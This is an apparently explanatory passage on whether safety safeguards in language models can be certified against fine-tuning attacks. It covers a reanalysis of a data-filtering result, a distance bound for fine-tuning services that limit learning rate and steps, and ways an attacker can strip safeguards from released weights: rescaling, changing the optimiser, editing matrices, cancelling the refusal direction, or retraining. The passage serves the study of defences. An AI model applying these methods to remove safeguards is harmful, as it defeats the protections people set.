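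On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points. The sampling error with 100 questions is about five points, and averaging over seeds does not reduce it because all the seeds used the same questions. The test also included the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had removed as guessable. The unscaled filtered model ended at 45.3%, almost exactly the score you would get on the full set by choosing the longest answer, so some of the gains may come from learning the format.

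The reanalysis used 293 updates on multiple-choice questions, which is a much shorter and different attack from 10,000 steps on scientific papers, and it did not repeat the longer one. No reply from O'Brien and colleagues was known as of early December 2026. Several of them had already argued, in the survey by Casper and colleagues, that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so they had never presented filtering as a guarantee.

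### Which attackers a proof could cover

A proof needs limits on what the attacker may do, and a fine-tuning service can impose them. Suppose the provider uses plain gradient descent, keeps the learning rate at or below η, clips gradients to norm c, and stops after T steps. Then the weights can't move farther than ηcT from where they started, whatever data the customer uploads. If no harmful model lies within that distance, no dataset can produce one through this service.

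If f = ab and the target is 2, the nearest successful weights are 0.59 away from (1, 1) and 0.125 away from (8, 1/8). With η = 0.1 and c = 1, the attacker needs at least 6 steps from the first point and 2 from the second. These numbers still depend on the scaling, but here the provider chooses it and the customer can't change it.

For a language model, the difficult part is proving that no harmful model lies nearby. The edit that cancels the refusal direction gives one harmful model whose distance the provider can calculate, so the certified distance must be smaller than that. Ruling out every closer harmful model would mean checking all possible weights within the certified distance, and none of these papers attempts it. Rosati and colleagues' theorem about recovery speed gives a number of steps that is enough for an attack to succeed, not a minimum that every attack needs. It holds under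 conditions on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

Once the weights are public, an attacker can rescale them before fine-tuning, change the optimiser, edit the matrices directly or publish an unlocked copy for others. An attacker can also train a comparable model from scratch or from the released model's outputs. The paper on locked weights treats the price of the cheaper of these two kinds of training as the most that any lock could cost an attacker. Pre-training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens costs about $1.9 million by the earlier estimate, so even a perfect lock on a model of that size could not cost an attacker more than that. No published proof establishes a minimum cost close to that figure.
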